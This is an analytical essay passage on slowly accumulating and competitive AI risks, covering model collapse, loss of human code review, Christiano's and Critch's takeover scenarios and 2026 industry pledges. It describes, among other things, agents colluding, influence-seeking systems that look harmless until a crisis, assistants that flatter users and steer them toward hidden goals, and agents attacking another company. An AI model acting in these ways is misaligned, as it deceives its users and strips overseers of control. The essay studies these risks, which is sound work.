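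Mythos 5 groups chose the right option about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so only 17–36% of the time, which is worse than a coin toss, because the facts all members shared favored the wrong option. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time, so the groups failed because of how they exchanged and weighed information. Each model ran 400 episodes, so chance can't explain a gap this large.

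In *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also observed conformity and collusion-like coordination in groups of agents that competed for resources, made joint decisions, or worked in a chain where each agent saw only what earlier agents had produced. These problems arose frequently in repeated trials, although nobody had instructed the agents to behave this way. The researchers conclude that safeguards on individual agents are not enough to prevent them.

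Making agents more sceptical would solve only one of the two problems Anthropic found. An agent that dismisses any report that conflicts with the others will catch a lying scout, but also ignore the only colleague who knows about the falsified job. Anthropic points out that people rely on institutions to help with this. Courts, for example, give less weight to witnesses who have something to gain, but also protect a lone witness. Agents could borrow some of these methods. If each member had to list what it knew before any discussion, the others would at least learn of a decisive fact, although they might still ignore it once they saw that most of the group disagreed.

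## Delayed and diffuse harms: how small effects add up unnoticed

Most of the failures described so far became visible within minutes or days. Other harms take years to appear, or are spread so thinly across many people that nobody has much reason to complain. People who wait for a visible failure before acting will deal with these harms late or never.

### Four features of slow harm

Words like "gradual" and "long-term" cover four different features, and a harm can have any one of them without the others.

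| Feature | Meaning | A harm with only this feature |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Time passes between the action and the visible harm | An agent deletes a company's only backup in March, and the company finds out in September, when a disk fails |
| Diffusion | Many people or causes share the harm, so each share is small and hard to trace | A billing agent overcharges ten million customers by one cent each on a single day |
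| Accumulation | New harm adds to earlier harm that has not gone away | Every month, an agent signs its principal up for another $10 monthly subscription, and every bill shows it |
| Threshold | A small further increase causes a much larger change | A server that can handle 100 requests a second fails at 101 |

Real harms often combine several features. Assad and colleagues found that margins at German petrol stations began to rise only about a year after all the competitors in a market had adopted pricing software. Each driver would lose only a couple of cents a litre, so the harm was both delayed and diffuse. But it did not accumulate in the sense used here, because paying too much for one tank of petrol doesn't make the next one more expensive. The harm from greenhouse gases has all four features. The gases come from nearly everyone, stay in the atmosphere, warm the climate years later,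 and may push parts of it past a point of no return.

The two harms also call for different checks. The company with the deleted backup suffers no loss until September, but it could find the problem in April by trying to restore a file. No customer will query a bill over one cent, but the billing company can see an unexplained $100,000 in its accounts.

### A register that slowly fills with errors

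Suppose 1,000 AI agents update a public register of company addresses, and each enters one wrong address a month. Staff find and correct 2% of the existing errors every month. Let *S*(*t*) be the number of errors after *t* months, in thousands. If *n* agents each add *h* a month and the staff repair a share *r*, then

*S*(*t* + 1) = (1 − *r*)*S*(*t*) + *nh*.

In this case *n* is 1,000, *h* is 0.001 and *r* is 0.02, so the agents together add 1 (a thousand errors) a month. At first there is little to correct and the total rises by almost that much. As errors build up, 2% of them becomes a larger number, and growth stops when corrections match new errors. This happens at *S* = *nh*/*r*, which is 50. For a register that starts without errors, the total after *t* months is

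*S*(*t*) = (*nh*/*r*)[1 − (1 − *r*)ᵗ].

Suppose also that public offices stop relying on the register once it contains 40,000 errors.

| Month | Errors with 1,000 agents | Errors with 500 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10,800 | 5,400 |
| 24 | 19,200 | 9,600 |
| 48 | 31,000 | 15,500 |
| 80 | 40,100 | 20,000 |
| Long run | 50,000 | 25,000 |

With 1,000 agents, the register passes the threshold after 80 months, or nearly seven years, but with 500 it never does. Removing one of the 1,000 agents would lower the long-run total only from 50,000 errors to 49,950.

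The register gains 1,000 errors in the first month and only about 200 in the eightieth. An administrator who tracked monthly growth would therefore think the problem was easing, while the total kept rising, until the offices gave up on the register.

A long period without trouble is also weak evidence of safety. With 2,000 agents, the register passes 40,000 errors after 26 months. With 801 agents, it takes 331 months (more than 27 years), and with 800 it never does. After ten years, nobody could tell the 800-agent and 801-agent cases apart by looking at the register.

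Acting late is much less effective than acting early. If the administrator halves the number of agents at month 80, the register stays above 30,000 errors for about another 55 months, because the remaining agents keep adding errors and the staff still correct only 2% of them a month. Even if the administrator removed all the agents, the register would stay above 30,000 errors for more than a year.

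In the administrator's case, someone can count the errors and everyone knows the threshold, but people rarely have either advantage in practice. Nobody has a comparable count for trust in a government or for the habit of checking what a machine says.

### Why a large harm can be hard to detect

Even a harm that people can count may be too thinly spread to show up. Suppose agents begin to process benefit claims, and the share of people who wrongly lose a payment rises from 1.0% to 1.1% a year. A researcher compares people whose offices use the agents with people whose offices don't. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference, the researcher needs about

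*m* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

people in each group. The number 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, while *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. With 0.010 and 0.011, *m* is about 163,000. The difference between the rates is squared in the denominator, which is why small effects need such large studies. A rise from 1% to 2% would take only about 2,300 people per group.

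Even a study with 10,000 people in each group would detect a difference between 100 expected cases in one group and 110 in the other only about one time in ten. In a country where 100 million people depend on such decisions, the same rise means 100,000 extra cases a year.

A bigger study would still be misleading if the offices that adopted agents were already busier or worse run. If every office adopts them at once, there is no comparison group. The people affected can't settle the question from their own experience either, because only one in eleven of the 1.1 million who lose a payment is an extra case, and the rejection letters don't show which.

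*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) gives three reasons why slow harms get less attention than sudden ones. First, a catastrophe is easy to picture and a chatbot's dangerous answer is easy to copy and inspect, but a slow change in someone's confidence or willingness to consider other views may leave no such record. Second, the cause is hard to establish, since a person who becomes isolated while using an assistant may have turned to it because of the isolation. Third, researchers have to choose what to measure, for how long and against what baseline.

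The term "trajectory neglect" describes how people underestimate harms that depend on a long history of use, because safety assessments look at single outputs and vivid disasters. For example, a user might keep asking an assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply may be kind and reasonable, but over many sessions the assistant may learn which explanations the user accepts and keep offering them, which makes other explanations harder for the user to consider.

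Li and colleagues say that the example is hypothetical. They have a good argument that tests of single answers cannot show that years of use are safe. It is harder to show that people underestimate the harm, because nobody knows even roughly how large it is.

### From many small harms to a collapse

A register that nobody trusts is a nuisance, but Kasirzadeh (2024) argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that many such harms could together cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity never recovers.

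Writers on existential risk from AI have mostly imagined an abrupt, large-scale event, which Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls a decisive catastrophe in "Two Types of AI Existential Risk: Decisive and Accumulative". In the best-known example, a superintelligent AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible takes over the resources it needs and gets rid of the people who might switch it off. In Kasirzadeh's accumulative alternative, ordinary AI systems cause many smaller disruptions over the years. These weaken society's ability to recover, until some trigger sets off an irreversible collapse. She compares this to the gradual build-up of greenhouse gases.

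A superintelligence could cause catastrophe by affecting every part of society at once. Ordinary AI systems each affect one area, such as finance or policing, but the damage in one area then makes the others more fragile.

If Kasirzadeh is right, researchers can't neatly separate existential risks from the everyday harms that AI ethics deals with. In a 2023 interview she mentions, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, distinguished his own worries from those of the ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not consider "existentially serious". On the accumulative view, discrimination or misinformation could become existentially serious when combined with other harms.

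Her main illustration is the "Perfect Storm MISTER", a scenario set in 2040. MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. The left column below follows her account, with a response that could plausibly hold back each step in the right column.

| What happens in the scenario | What could hold it back |
|---|---|
| Deepfakes and personalised propaganda make rational public debate nearly impossible | People learn to distrust unverified material and look for sources that check it |
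| Criminals take over household devices and use them in ever more sophisticated attacks on power grids | Each attack shows operators what to repair |
| Governments expand AI surveillance, people censor themselves, and profiling leads to unjust treatment | Courts and voters restrict surveillance |
| Automation eliminates nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% come to control over 70% of wealth | People who have lost their jobs vote for higher taxes and public support |
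| An AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents | Engineers isolate the damaged parts and restart the rest |
| Markets crash, riots break out, and distrust hampers efforts to restore order | Exchanges pause trading, and neighbours help one another |
| Governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars | Countries that still have power send equipment and aid |

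None of these responses is certain to work. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, one of them, a universal basic income, fails because of political constraints and corporate resistance to the necessary taxes, which is plausible. But the catastrophe requires nearly every response to fail, in areas as different as electricity supply and elections, and the scenario explains only some of those failures.

The flash crash of 2010 involved reinforcing feedback, but prices began to recover just after a five-second pause in trading. An exchange can build in such a pause because it controls the market and the fall is obvious. It is harder to see who would call a pause during a fifteen-year decline in public trust.

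In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kasirzadeh's scenario includes only feedback that makes things worse. That is a fair description of the scenario but a less fair one of her theory, which allows for temporary recoveries. Kasirzadeh also assumes that a society's capacity to correct itself shrinks as damage builds up, and she lists the point at which restraining feedback fails as an open research question.

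The result depends mostly on that assumption, as the register example shows. So far the staff have always corrected 2% of the errors. Suppose instead that this falls to 1% once there are more than 40,000 errors, because offices that stop using the register also stop reporting its mistakes. With 1,000 agents, the total now rises towards 100,000. If the administrator halves the number of agents at month 80, the total still rises towards 50,000 instead of falling to 25,000, although the same 500 agents would have been harmless if there had never been more of them. To get the total back below 40,000, the administrator would have to cut the number of agents to fewer than 400.

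Now suppose the staff become alarmed at 30,000 errors and double their efforts, correcting 4% a month while the total is above that level. The total then stays around 30,000 and never reaches the threshold, even with all 1,000 agents at work.

Both versions are easy to believe, and they lead to opposite outcomes. Which is closer to the truth depends largely on whether people notice the damage while they can still repair it. Kasirzadeh offers some reasons to expect weaker repair, such as distrust that gets in the way of restoring order, but she gives no evidence of how strong the effect would be and calls for computer simulations to find out. She claims only that there is no inherent reason to think accumulative catastrophe less plausible than the decisive kind, not that it is likely.

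The trigger is another weak point. In her general account, a modest disturbance could bring down a fragile society, but the trigger in the scenario is a simultaneous attack on power grids across three continents, which would be a disaster for a healthy society too. To show what the accumulated damage contributed, the scenario would need a comparison in which a society without that damage suffers the same attack and recovers.

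Kasirzadeh discusses two objections to her hypothesis. The first is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and that COVID-19 grew quickly from a regional crisis into a global emergency. This is true, but connections also speed up recovery, since countries can share vaccines, spare parts and money. The second objection is that nobody could track so many small effects. She answers that this complexity is realistic and a reason to build better monitoring. That makes sense for a regulator, but it doesn't help much in judging whether the hypothesis is correct, because almost any period of slow decline would fit it.

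### Social media as a precedent

Social media gives some idea of how a technology can affect people a little at a time over many years. Li and colleagues use it to argue that a whole can be harmful even when each of its parts is harmless. A moderator can check every post in a teenager's feed and find nothing wrong, even though the feed shows little except other people's better-looking lives.

Several studies support separate steps by which online media could gradually reinforce people's views and behavior. Brady and colleagues (2021) found that people who received positive feedback for expressing moral outrage online were more likely to express it again. Cinelli and colleagues (2021) found that users with similar views tend to cluster and that information spreads selectively among them. Slater (2007) proposed a theory of how such steps could form a loop, in which people choose media that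 suit their views, the media strengthen those views, and the stronger views affect what people choose next. The theory doesn't predict endless escalation, because other experiences can weaken the loop.

The evidence that this causes harm is much more disputed. Brady's team measured what people wrote, and someone can write angrier posts without being angrier. Clustering doesn't show that people in a cluster become radical. Beyens and colleagues (2020) found a positive relationship between social media use and momentary well-being for some adolescents, a negative one for others, and little or none for the rest. These were associations, so some teenagers may have used social media more because they were unhappy.

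An average can hide such differences. If use lowers well-being by 5 points for one child in ten, raises it by 5 points for another one in ten, and doesn't affect the rest, the average change is zero. Parents who report harm and parents who report benefit could both be right. But researchers who search for harmed subgroups will also find some by chance, as Li and colleagues warn, so a weak average effect doesn't prove hidden harm.

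Obvious remedies can also make the problem worse. Bail and colleagues (2018) found that showing people opposing views can increase political polarisation, even though it ought to help if narrow feeds make people more extreme.

Li and colleagues suspect that chatbots could tighten the loop. A social media feed mainly chooses among existing posts, whereas a chatbot can write a new argument in reply to the user's latest objection. It can also ask questions, remember the answers where memory is switched on, and use what it learns about a user's relationships when giving advice about work or shopping. They describe a possible sequence in which an assistant's constant agreement encourages a user to return and reveal more, and the assistant later uses what it has learned to steer the user towards an undisclosed goal. Some research supports each part, but no study has shown the whole sequence, and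 they present it as something to test.

Early experiments with chatbots have produced mixed results, as has research on social media. De Freitas and colleagues (2026) found that using AI companions reduced loneliness, at least in the short term. Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reported that using a sycophantic AI (one that agrees too readily) for three weeks affected how people sought advice and how satisfying they found their real-world social interactions.

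A four-week experiment by Fang and colleagues (2025) shows how easy it is to misread data on the effects of chatbots. The researchers randomly assigned people to different kinds of chatbot and conversation, and found no significant effects on the outcomes they measured. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but the researchers had not assigned the amount of use, so the heavy users may have been worse off for other reasons. The experiment was also short compared with the years over which people use these products.

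The precedent is much stronger evidence that slow effects are hard to measure than that they are large. It is also only partly about interacting agents. A person who becomes too dependent on one assistant would be harmed even if no other AI system existed, so this harm is not emergent, although it is diffuse when millions of people experience it.

### Models that learn from other models

Training on AI-generated text comes closer to an emergent harm, and researchers can test it under controlled conditions. Darius and colleagues describe a loop in which new models train on web text that earlier models wrote. The combined output of all these models might change the web, even though each model's output hardly does.

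*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) showed that training models on the output of earlier models can cause "model collapse". In early collapse, a model loses information about rare cases. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety.

Rare cases disappear because every training set is a limited sample. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 is about a rare disease, and a model generates 1,000 sentences for its successor to learn from. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the disease. If that happens, the successor never learns about it, and neither does any later model that trains only on its predecessor's output. After ten generations, the chance that the disease has vanished is about 84%. This can happen even if every model reproduces the frequencies in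 its training data exactly.

To test this on language, Shumailov and colleagues trained a small model on Wikipedia text, had it generate a new data set of the same size, trained the next model on that, and so on. Over the generations, the models got worse at predicting real text, as measured by perplexity. The fifth-generation model continued a passage about medieval church towers with text about something translated into more than 100 languages. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, the models got only slightly worse.

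Most of these tests assume that developers throw away old data, which they have little reason to do. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on simple children's stories, either replacing the data in each round or adding the new data to the old. Errors increased with each round when they replaced the data, but stayed the same or fell when they kept everything.

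They also proved a version of this result for linear regression, a simple statistical method. If each generation replaces the data, every round adds the same amount of error, so ten rounds add 10 units. If data accumulate, the tenth round's data are only a tenth of the total, and the error they add is one hundredth of a unit, because the squared error depends on the square of that share. The total is then

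1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

which comes to about 1.55 after ten rounds and never exceeds 1.65, however many rounds follow. Simply generating more text is not enough. If each round uses a larger set of purely synthetic data, the total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, which is about 2.9 after ten rounds and keeps growing without limit.

Keeping the old data takes little effort, and it is the kind of restraint that the Perfect Storm scenario lacks. But in a test with pictures of faces, errors still increased slowly even with the old data, and the models stopped generating details such as glasses.

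Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that much of the alarm comes from confusion over words. They examined 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse. In one case, an image model's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran the test called this collapse because the error had increased. Gerstgrasser and colleagues looked at the same graph and saw a model that had avoided collapse, because the error had stopped increasing. (Schaeffer worked on both the reply and the later review, so these are not independent views.)

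Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) found in *Strong Model Collapse* that even 1% of synthetic data can be enough to stop larger training sets from improving a model. The difference between definitions also explains the apparent conflict with the proof by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, since an error can stay within a limit and still not shrink when developers add more data. This would matter to a company that has spent heavily on that data, even if its models never started producing nonsense.

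Later results are mixed. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found in large-scale tests that a single round of training on synthetic text does not necessarily make a model worse. It attributes most of the benefit to text that a model had rephrased from existing sources, and reports that invented textbook-style material often did damage even when mixed with plenty of natural text. For many rounds of training, *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) reports that small fixed shares of human data are not enough to stop collapse, and that more is needed than earlier work implied. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that even keeping all the old data prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions.

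These studies mostly follow one model that learns from its own output, whereas real models learn from each other's. In *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, Wu, Zhou and Su (2026) represented these relationships as a network with an arrow from each source to each model that learns from it. They proved, for several standard statistical methods, that whether a model collapses depends on the arrows. A model avoids collapse if everything it learns from can be traced back, directly or indirectly, to a stable source such as human data.

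A model can collapse even when one of its sources is good. In an example from Wu and colleagues, one model learns only from itself, another learns from that model and from a stable source, and both collapse. A careful developer can therefore suffer from someone else's carelessness without knowing it, because web pages don't list the models used to write them.

The number of different models matters as well. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) divided a fixed amount of text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 small models. In each of ten rounds, they pooled the models' output, shuffled it and shared it out again as training data. The single model did best at the start because it trained on all the data, but it deteriorated quickly. The group of 16 started badly and improved. Over all ten rounds, the group of four performed best on average.

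A developer who compared these arrangements after two rounds would have chosen the single model, which got worse fastest. This delayed harm is visible on a graph. With larger models, the less varied groups declined more steeply, and variety still helped when Hodel and West replaced 10% of the synthetic text with original text in every round. But even their larger models were tiny by present standards, and no company trains mainly on its own unfiltered output, so the experiment is weak evidence of how fast real models would decline, if they did at all.

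Schaeffer and colleagues consider a general breakdown of future models avoidable, but they warn that losing rare data could harm marginalised groups most. Ordinary tests would barely show the loss. If questions about rare subjects make up 1% of a test and a model's accuracy on them drops from 80% to 40%, its overall score falls by only 0.4 percentage points. A new model could make up for that by improving elsewhere, and its developer would report progress. Keeping the original text would protect the rare subjects, as long as developers can still tell which text people wrote. That is getting harder. Wu and colleagues describe a web filling up with synthetic content that nobody can distinguish from real content.

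## Competition as a reason to remove people from decisions

People who check what agents do can catch slow damage while it is still small. But checking takes time and money, and a company that keeps doing it may lose business to rivals that have stopped. Each company may then stop checking, even though all of them would rather continue. This is the same prisoner's dilemma that the two coding agents faced, except that a company that keeps checking for too long can go out of business.

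### How fast firms without review could take over

Suppose firms that let agents act without human review start with 5% of a market, and their sales grow 10% a year faster than those of firms that keep it. At the start, they sell $1 for every $19 that the careful firms sell, and this ratio rises by a factor of 1.1 each year. They reach 95% of the market when they sell $19 for every $1, which takes a 361-fold rise in the ratio. If *k* is the yearly factor, the number of years is

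*t* = ln 361 / ln *k*.

| Yearly growth advantage | Share after 10 years | Years to reach 50% | Years to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.5% | 296 | 592 |
| 10% | 12% | 31 | 62 |
| 50% | 75% | 7 | 15 |

The result depends almost entirely on the size of the advantage, and 10% a year is large. To gain that much on a careful firm that grows 10% a year by reinvesting all its profits, a firm without review has to grow 21%, so dropping review must save it 11% of its capital every year. Few firms spend that much on checking. The delay may cost more than the reviewers' wages, though, if an agent finishes a job in an hour and then waits two days for approval.

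The model leaves out the mistakes that reviewers catch. Suppose a firm without review also has a 10% chance each year of losing half its business to an accident. On average, its advantage shrinks from 10% to 4.5%, and reaching 95% of the market takes about 134 years instead of 62. If the chance of an accident is above about 18%, firms without review lose market share. But if they all use the same AI model and fail in the same year, they may gain customers for a long time before the accident, and some firms with review may have closed by then.

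Firms in the model also never change how they review decisions. In practice, a manager who sees a competitor pulling ahead can drop review within a month, so the shift away from review could be much faster than the table shows. Firms can also copy a cheaper way of reviewing, or bring reviewers back after an accident.

### Goals that are easy to measure

Firms can push people out of decisions without meaning to. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *What failure looks like* (2019) that machine learning mainly helps with goals that are easy to measure over short periods. A program can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether electing her would lead to the kind of society Bob wants.

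Suppose a city gives its security contract to whichever of two companies reduces reported crime more. There are 1,000 crimes a year, and victims report 600 of them. One company prevents 100 crimes, so reports fall to about 540. Its competitor prevents none, but makes reporting so tedious that victims report only 400. The competitor wins the contract, and the company that prevented crimes has to copy it or leave the market.

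An official who knows the city well might notice that the figures are misleading. Christiano expects people to keep correcting bad measures like this for a while, until the systems become too complex for human reasoning. Correcting them will then require automated trial and error too, which needs another easily measured goal. He doubts there will be a clear moment when everyone agrees things have gone wrong, because people really will be getting richer for a time. Some countries may try to slow down, but he expects them to fall behind economically and militarily.

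The second half of the essay describes a more sudden danger. Training may produce systems that seek influence, because performing well in training is a good way to gain it. Such systems would be useful and look harmless until a shock such as a war or a cyberattack, when many automated systems might fail at once, leaving people unable to recover control.

Both halves of the essay describe what happens if developers fail to make AI systems try to do what their principals want. Christiano wrote in the comments that his median expectation was that people would solve this problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. One reader objected that the essay seems to assume human reasoning stays as it is, although people could use AI to reason better. The city, for example, could have an agent survey a random sample of residents about crime. This objection is good if the people in charge want to know the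 truth, but weaker if they were elected for bringing down the reported figure.

### The production web

Competition is central to a scenario by AI researcher Andrew Critch in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). A robust agent-agnostic process tends to continue no matter who carries out each step. Critch compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who walks in front. To keep one person away from the restaurant, it may be easier to change the whole group's plan. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, wrote in a comment (as tkgilbert) that market roles, such as producer and consumer, explain these processes better than the choices of particular firms do.

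In Critch's main story, companies adopt software that can do most of a manager's job, and those that don't adopt it fall behind. The most automated companies begin to trade mainly with one another, in industries such as construction, materials and utilities. They eventually replace nearly all their workers and form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. Regulators can't follow what the companies are doing, and courts find no harm to consumers because goods are cheap and plentiful. By the time people realise that the companies' goals conflict with human survival, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies gradually use up resources that people need to live.

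Critch then describes variations of this scenario that all end the same way. In one, companies automate engineering before management. In another, banks automate as well and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract more of the companies and prosper, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. Critch concludes that making each agent safe is valuable but probably not enough, and that societies also need to reduce the competitive pressure.

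These variations show that the order of events may not matter if competitive pressure is strong and constant. Because every version assumes this pressure, they don't show that it is actually that strong.

A shorter story about war illustrates how keeping a person in a decision may not help. Two countries build systems to detect an attack, and each promises total retaliation. In one version the systems retaliate automatically, and in the other people decide, but under orders to retaliate if their system reports an attack. A false alarm causes a catastrophic war in both versions. The people add little protection because they have no independent information and no freedom to wait.

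Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell later included the production web in *TASRA* (2023), which sorts large-scale risks from AI into six types by who is responsible. The production web belongs to the first type, in which no one in particular is mainly to blame. The other types cover technology whose effects are larger or worse than its makers expected, companies that knowingly accept harm to others, and deliberate misuse by criminals or states. This taxonomy helps in deciding whom to regulate, but it doesn't show how likely each type is.

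### Agents that warn the people they work for

The main objection to Critch's story is that agents loyal to their principals would not let it happen. In the discussion of the post, Christiano asked why an automated chief executive that served its shareholders wouldn't explain the situation to the board. Critch answered that the board would already have told it to check in less often, because the meetings slowed the company down. Each board would regret this but feel unable to reverse the decision unless the other boards did too. Christiano replied that it is a standard example of misalignment when an agent keeps its principal satisfied from day to day while drifting away from what the principal really wants.

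Part of this dispute is about words. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and worries about small shortfalls that compound. He points out that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. But the comparison only works if nobody corrects the shortfalls along the way, and a loyal agent could help correct them quickly.

They also disagree about how much of a competitive disadvantage it is to respect human values. Christiano thinks the disadvantage is very small. He estimates that if a group saves 95% of its income in a world where the average is 99%, its share of the economy will fall by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold. If growth is proportional to saving, the share falls by only about a third, which strengthens his point. Critch expects coordination to take a lot of resources and thinks ruthless groups could gain a real advantage early on,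 partly because others would copy them. Their disagreement corresponds to the difference between the 1% and 50% rows in the selection model.

Another commenter argued that governments would step in. The United States, its allies and China control most of the world economy and have regulated companies for much less serious reasons than the risk of human extinction. The commenter argued that if their AI advisers honestly warned them of a coming catastrophe, these governments would be few enough to reach an agreement and powerful enough to enforce it. Another reply was that leaders might not know which advisers to trust, since a system that does well in many fields may still be bad at predicting wars.

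Honest advice would help most with a danger that is large and easy to foresee, but it wouldn't by itself change any firm's incentives. An adviser could truthfully tell every firm in the selection model that they would all be better off keeping review, and that any firm that dropped it would still grow 10% faster. Advisers could help the firms write an agreement and check that everyone follows it, but the firms would have to be willing to sign. If the harm is slow and spread over many people, even a good adviser may not be able to predict when it will become serious.

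### When agents write more than people can check

Software companies offer some of the best evidence so far, because they record who reviewed each change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double each engineer's output within a year. The company measured output by the number of merged pull requests (proposed changes that become part of the shared code). The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

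| Measure | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many without writing anything. Because there were more reviewers, more pull requests probably received written comments, but those pull requests made up a much smaller share of the code.

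This doesn't seem to have caused a sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same, and fixes were no more likely than new features to follow a change labelled as AI-written. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects, as well as code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. The company's official measure counted merged pull requests, so it recorded the extra output but not the loss of review, which is the problem Christiano describes.

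The study supports only part of the competitive mechanism. It shows that people check a smaller share of the work when agents speed up production and managers reward speed. It doesn't show that companies lost customers by keeping full review, because it covers one company and the pressure came from its own management. The company was also unusually enthusiastic about AI and set no limits on its use.

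Open-source software shows a similar pattern. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, examined AI projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the number of human comments per line of code fell by 64% for pull requests with signs of AI use and by 54% for the rest. People still reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without signs of AI use, the same share as before. The amount of code from a typical regular contributor nearly tripled, so people may be writing about as many comments as before, spread over far more code. The comparison between the two groups of pull requests is rough because some AI use goes undetected.

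*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests written by people with AI were closed without explicit review. Changes from people who didn't own any of the code were approved faster and with less scrutiny than changes from core members. One would expect careful reviewers to do the opposite, because outsiders are less likely to know what a change might break.

Companies that build AI are under the same strain. Bodkin and colleagues quote a prediction by Anthropic that human review will become the bottleneck if people can't review code as fast as its Claude models write it. They also quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." One researcher's remark doesn't establish how common this is.

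### When reviewers lose their skills

Review is worth less if reviewers get worse at it. Suppose a firm checks 100 changes for $50 each, a total of $5,000, and ten of them each contain a mistake that would cost $2,000. A reviewer who catches four mistakes saves the firm $8,000, which is more than the checks cost. If the reviewer gets out of practice and catches only two, the saving falls to $4,000 and the firm does better without the checks, even if it has no competitors. Hiring the reviewer back later wouldn't immediately restore the lost skill.

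*Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues, 2026) looked for risks of this kind across 2,078 job tasks. Loss of workers' skills and of their ability to oversee agents made up 21.3% of the risks. This loss mostly appeared where an agent assists a worker, so people can lose these abilities even when they stay involved in the work.

The 21.3% is a share of scenarios, not of workers. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI language model, wrote nearly all of the scenarios from a prompt that asked it to consider how people interact with agents. Workers in ten occupations gave a sample of them an average plausibility rating of 4.03 out of 5. The list is therefore a good guide to what to look for, but it doesn't show that anyone's skills have declined.

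Experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), which Bodkin and colleagues describe, provide better evidence. Developers had to learn an unfamiliar programming library, with or without AI. Using AI impaired their understanding of the concepts and their ability to read and debug code, and on average it didn't make them significantly faster. These results are about learning something new, and an expert who already knows a system may lose the skill more slowly or keep it by practising.

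### Attempts to slow down together

In February 2026, Anthropic changed a safety pledge for a reason very close to the one in the selection model. The company had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is good evidence that competition can weaken a promise that one company makes alone, but it isn't evidence that the company would have lost ground by keeping the promise.

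Later that year, OpenAI did pause some of its work without waiting for its competitors. In August, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, it announced a two-week pause in part of its training, according to Axios. The Associated Press reported a further pause in the training of OpenAI's latest models in September. But both pauses followed incidents that were sudden, public and easy to trace to one company, and slow harms rarely produce such incidents.

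On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the main call for joint restraint, an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed with the call and promised to match that commitment.

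Evaluators inside a company could make a later agreement to slow down more credible, because each company would have some way of knowing whether the others were keeping it. Their presence doesn't itself slow the company down. Bodkin and colleagues point out that neither company's commitment includes testing whether employees understand what their AI systems produce. They also describe a proposal by Lifland and colleagues (2026) to limit the computing power used in AI capabilities research and require a delay before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. The delay would give people more time to examine the new model, though it wouldn't guarantee that they did so.

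Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, ETV Bharat reported, though he also said Meta had delayed a model over safety concerns. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit described it as voluntary and legally unenforceable. The Associated Press reported that Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI.

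In the selection model, a partial agreement may not be enough. Suppose firms with 80% of the market agree to keep human review, and the firms with the other 20% grow 10% a year faster without it. The firms outside the agreement reach 95% of the market in about 45 years, or in about 11 if they grow 50% a year faster. The agreement delays the loss of human review, but it lasts only if its members can bring the other firms in or remove their growth advantage.

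By early October 2026, the companies had agreed on more outside scrutiny but not on a binding limit to how fast they develop AI. A few weeks is too short to judge whether the voluntary steps will lead to one. Even a company that slows the release of new models can still let the models it already has make more of its decisions.

### Laws and customers that keep people in place

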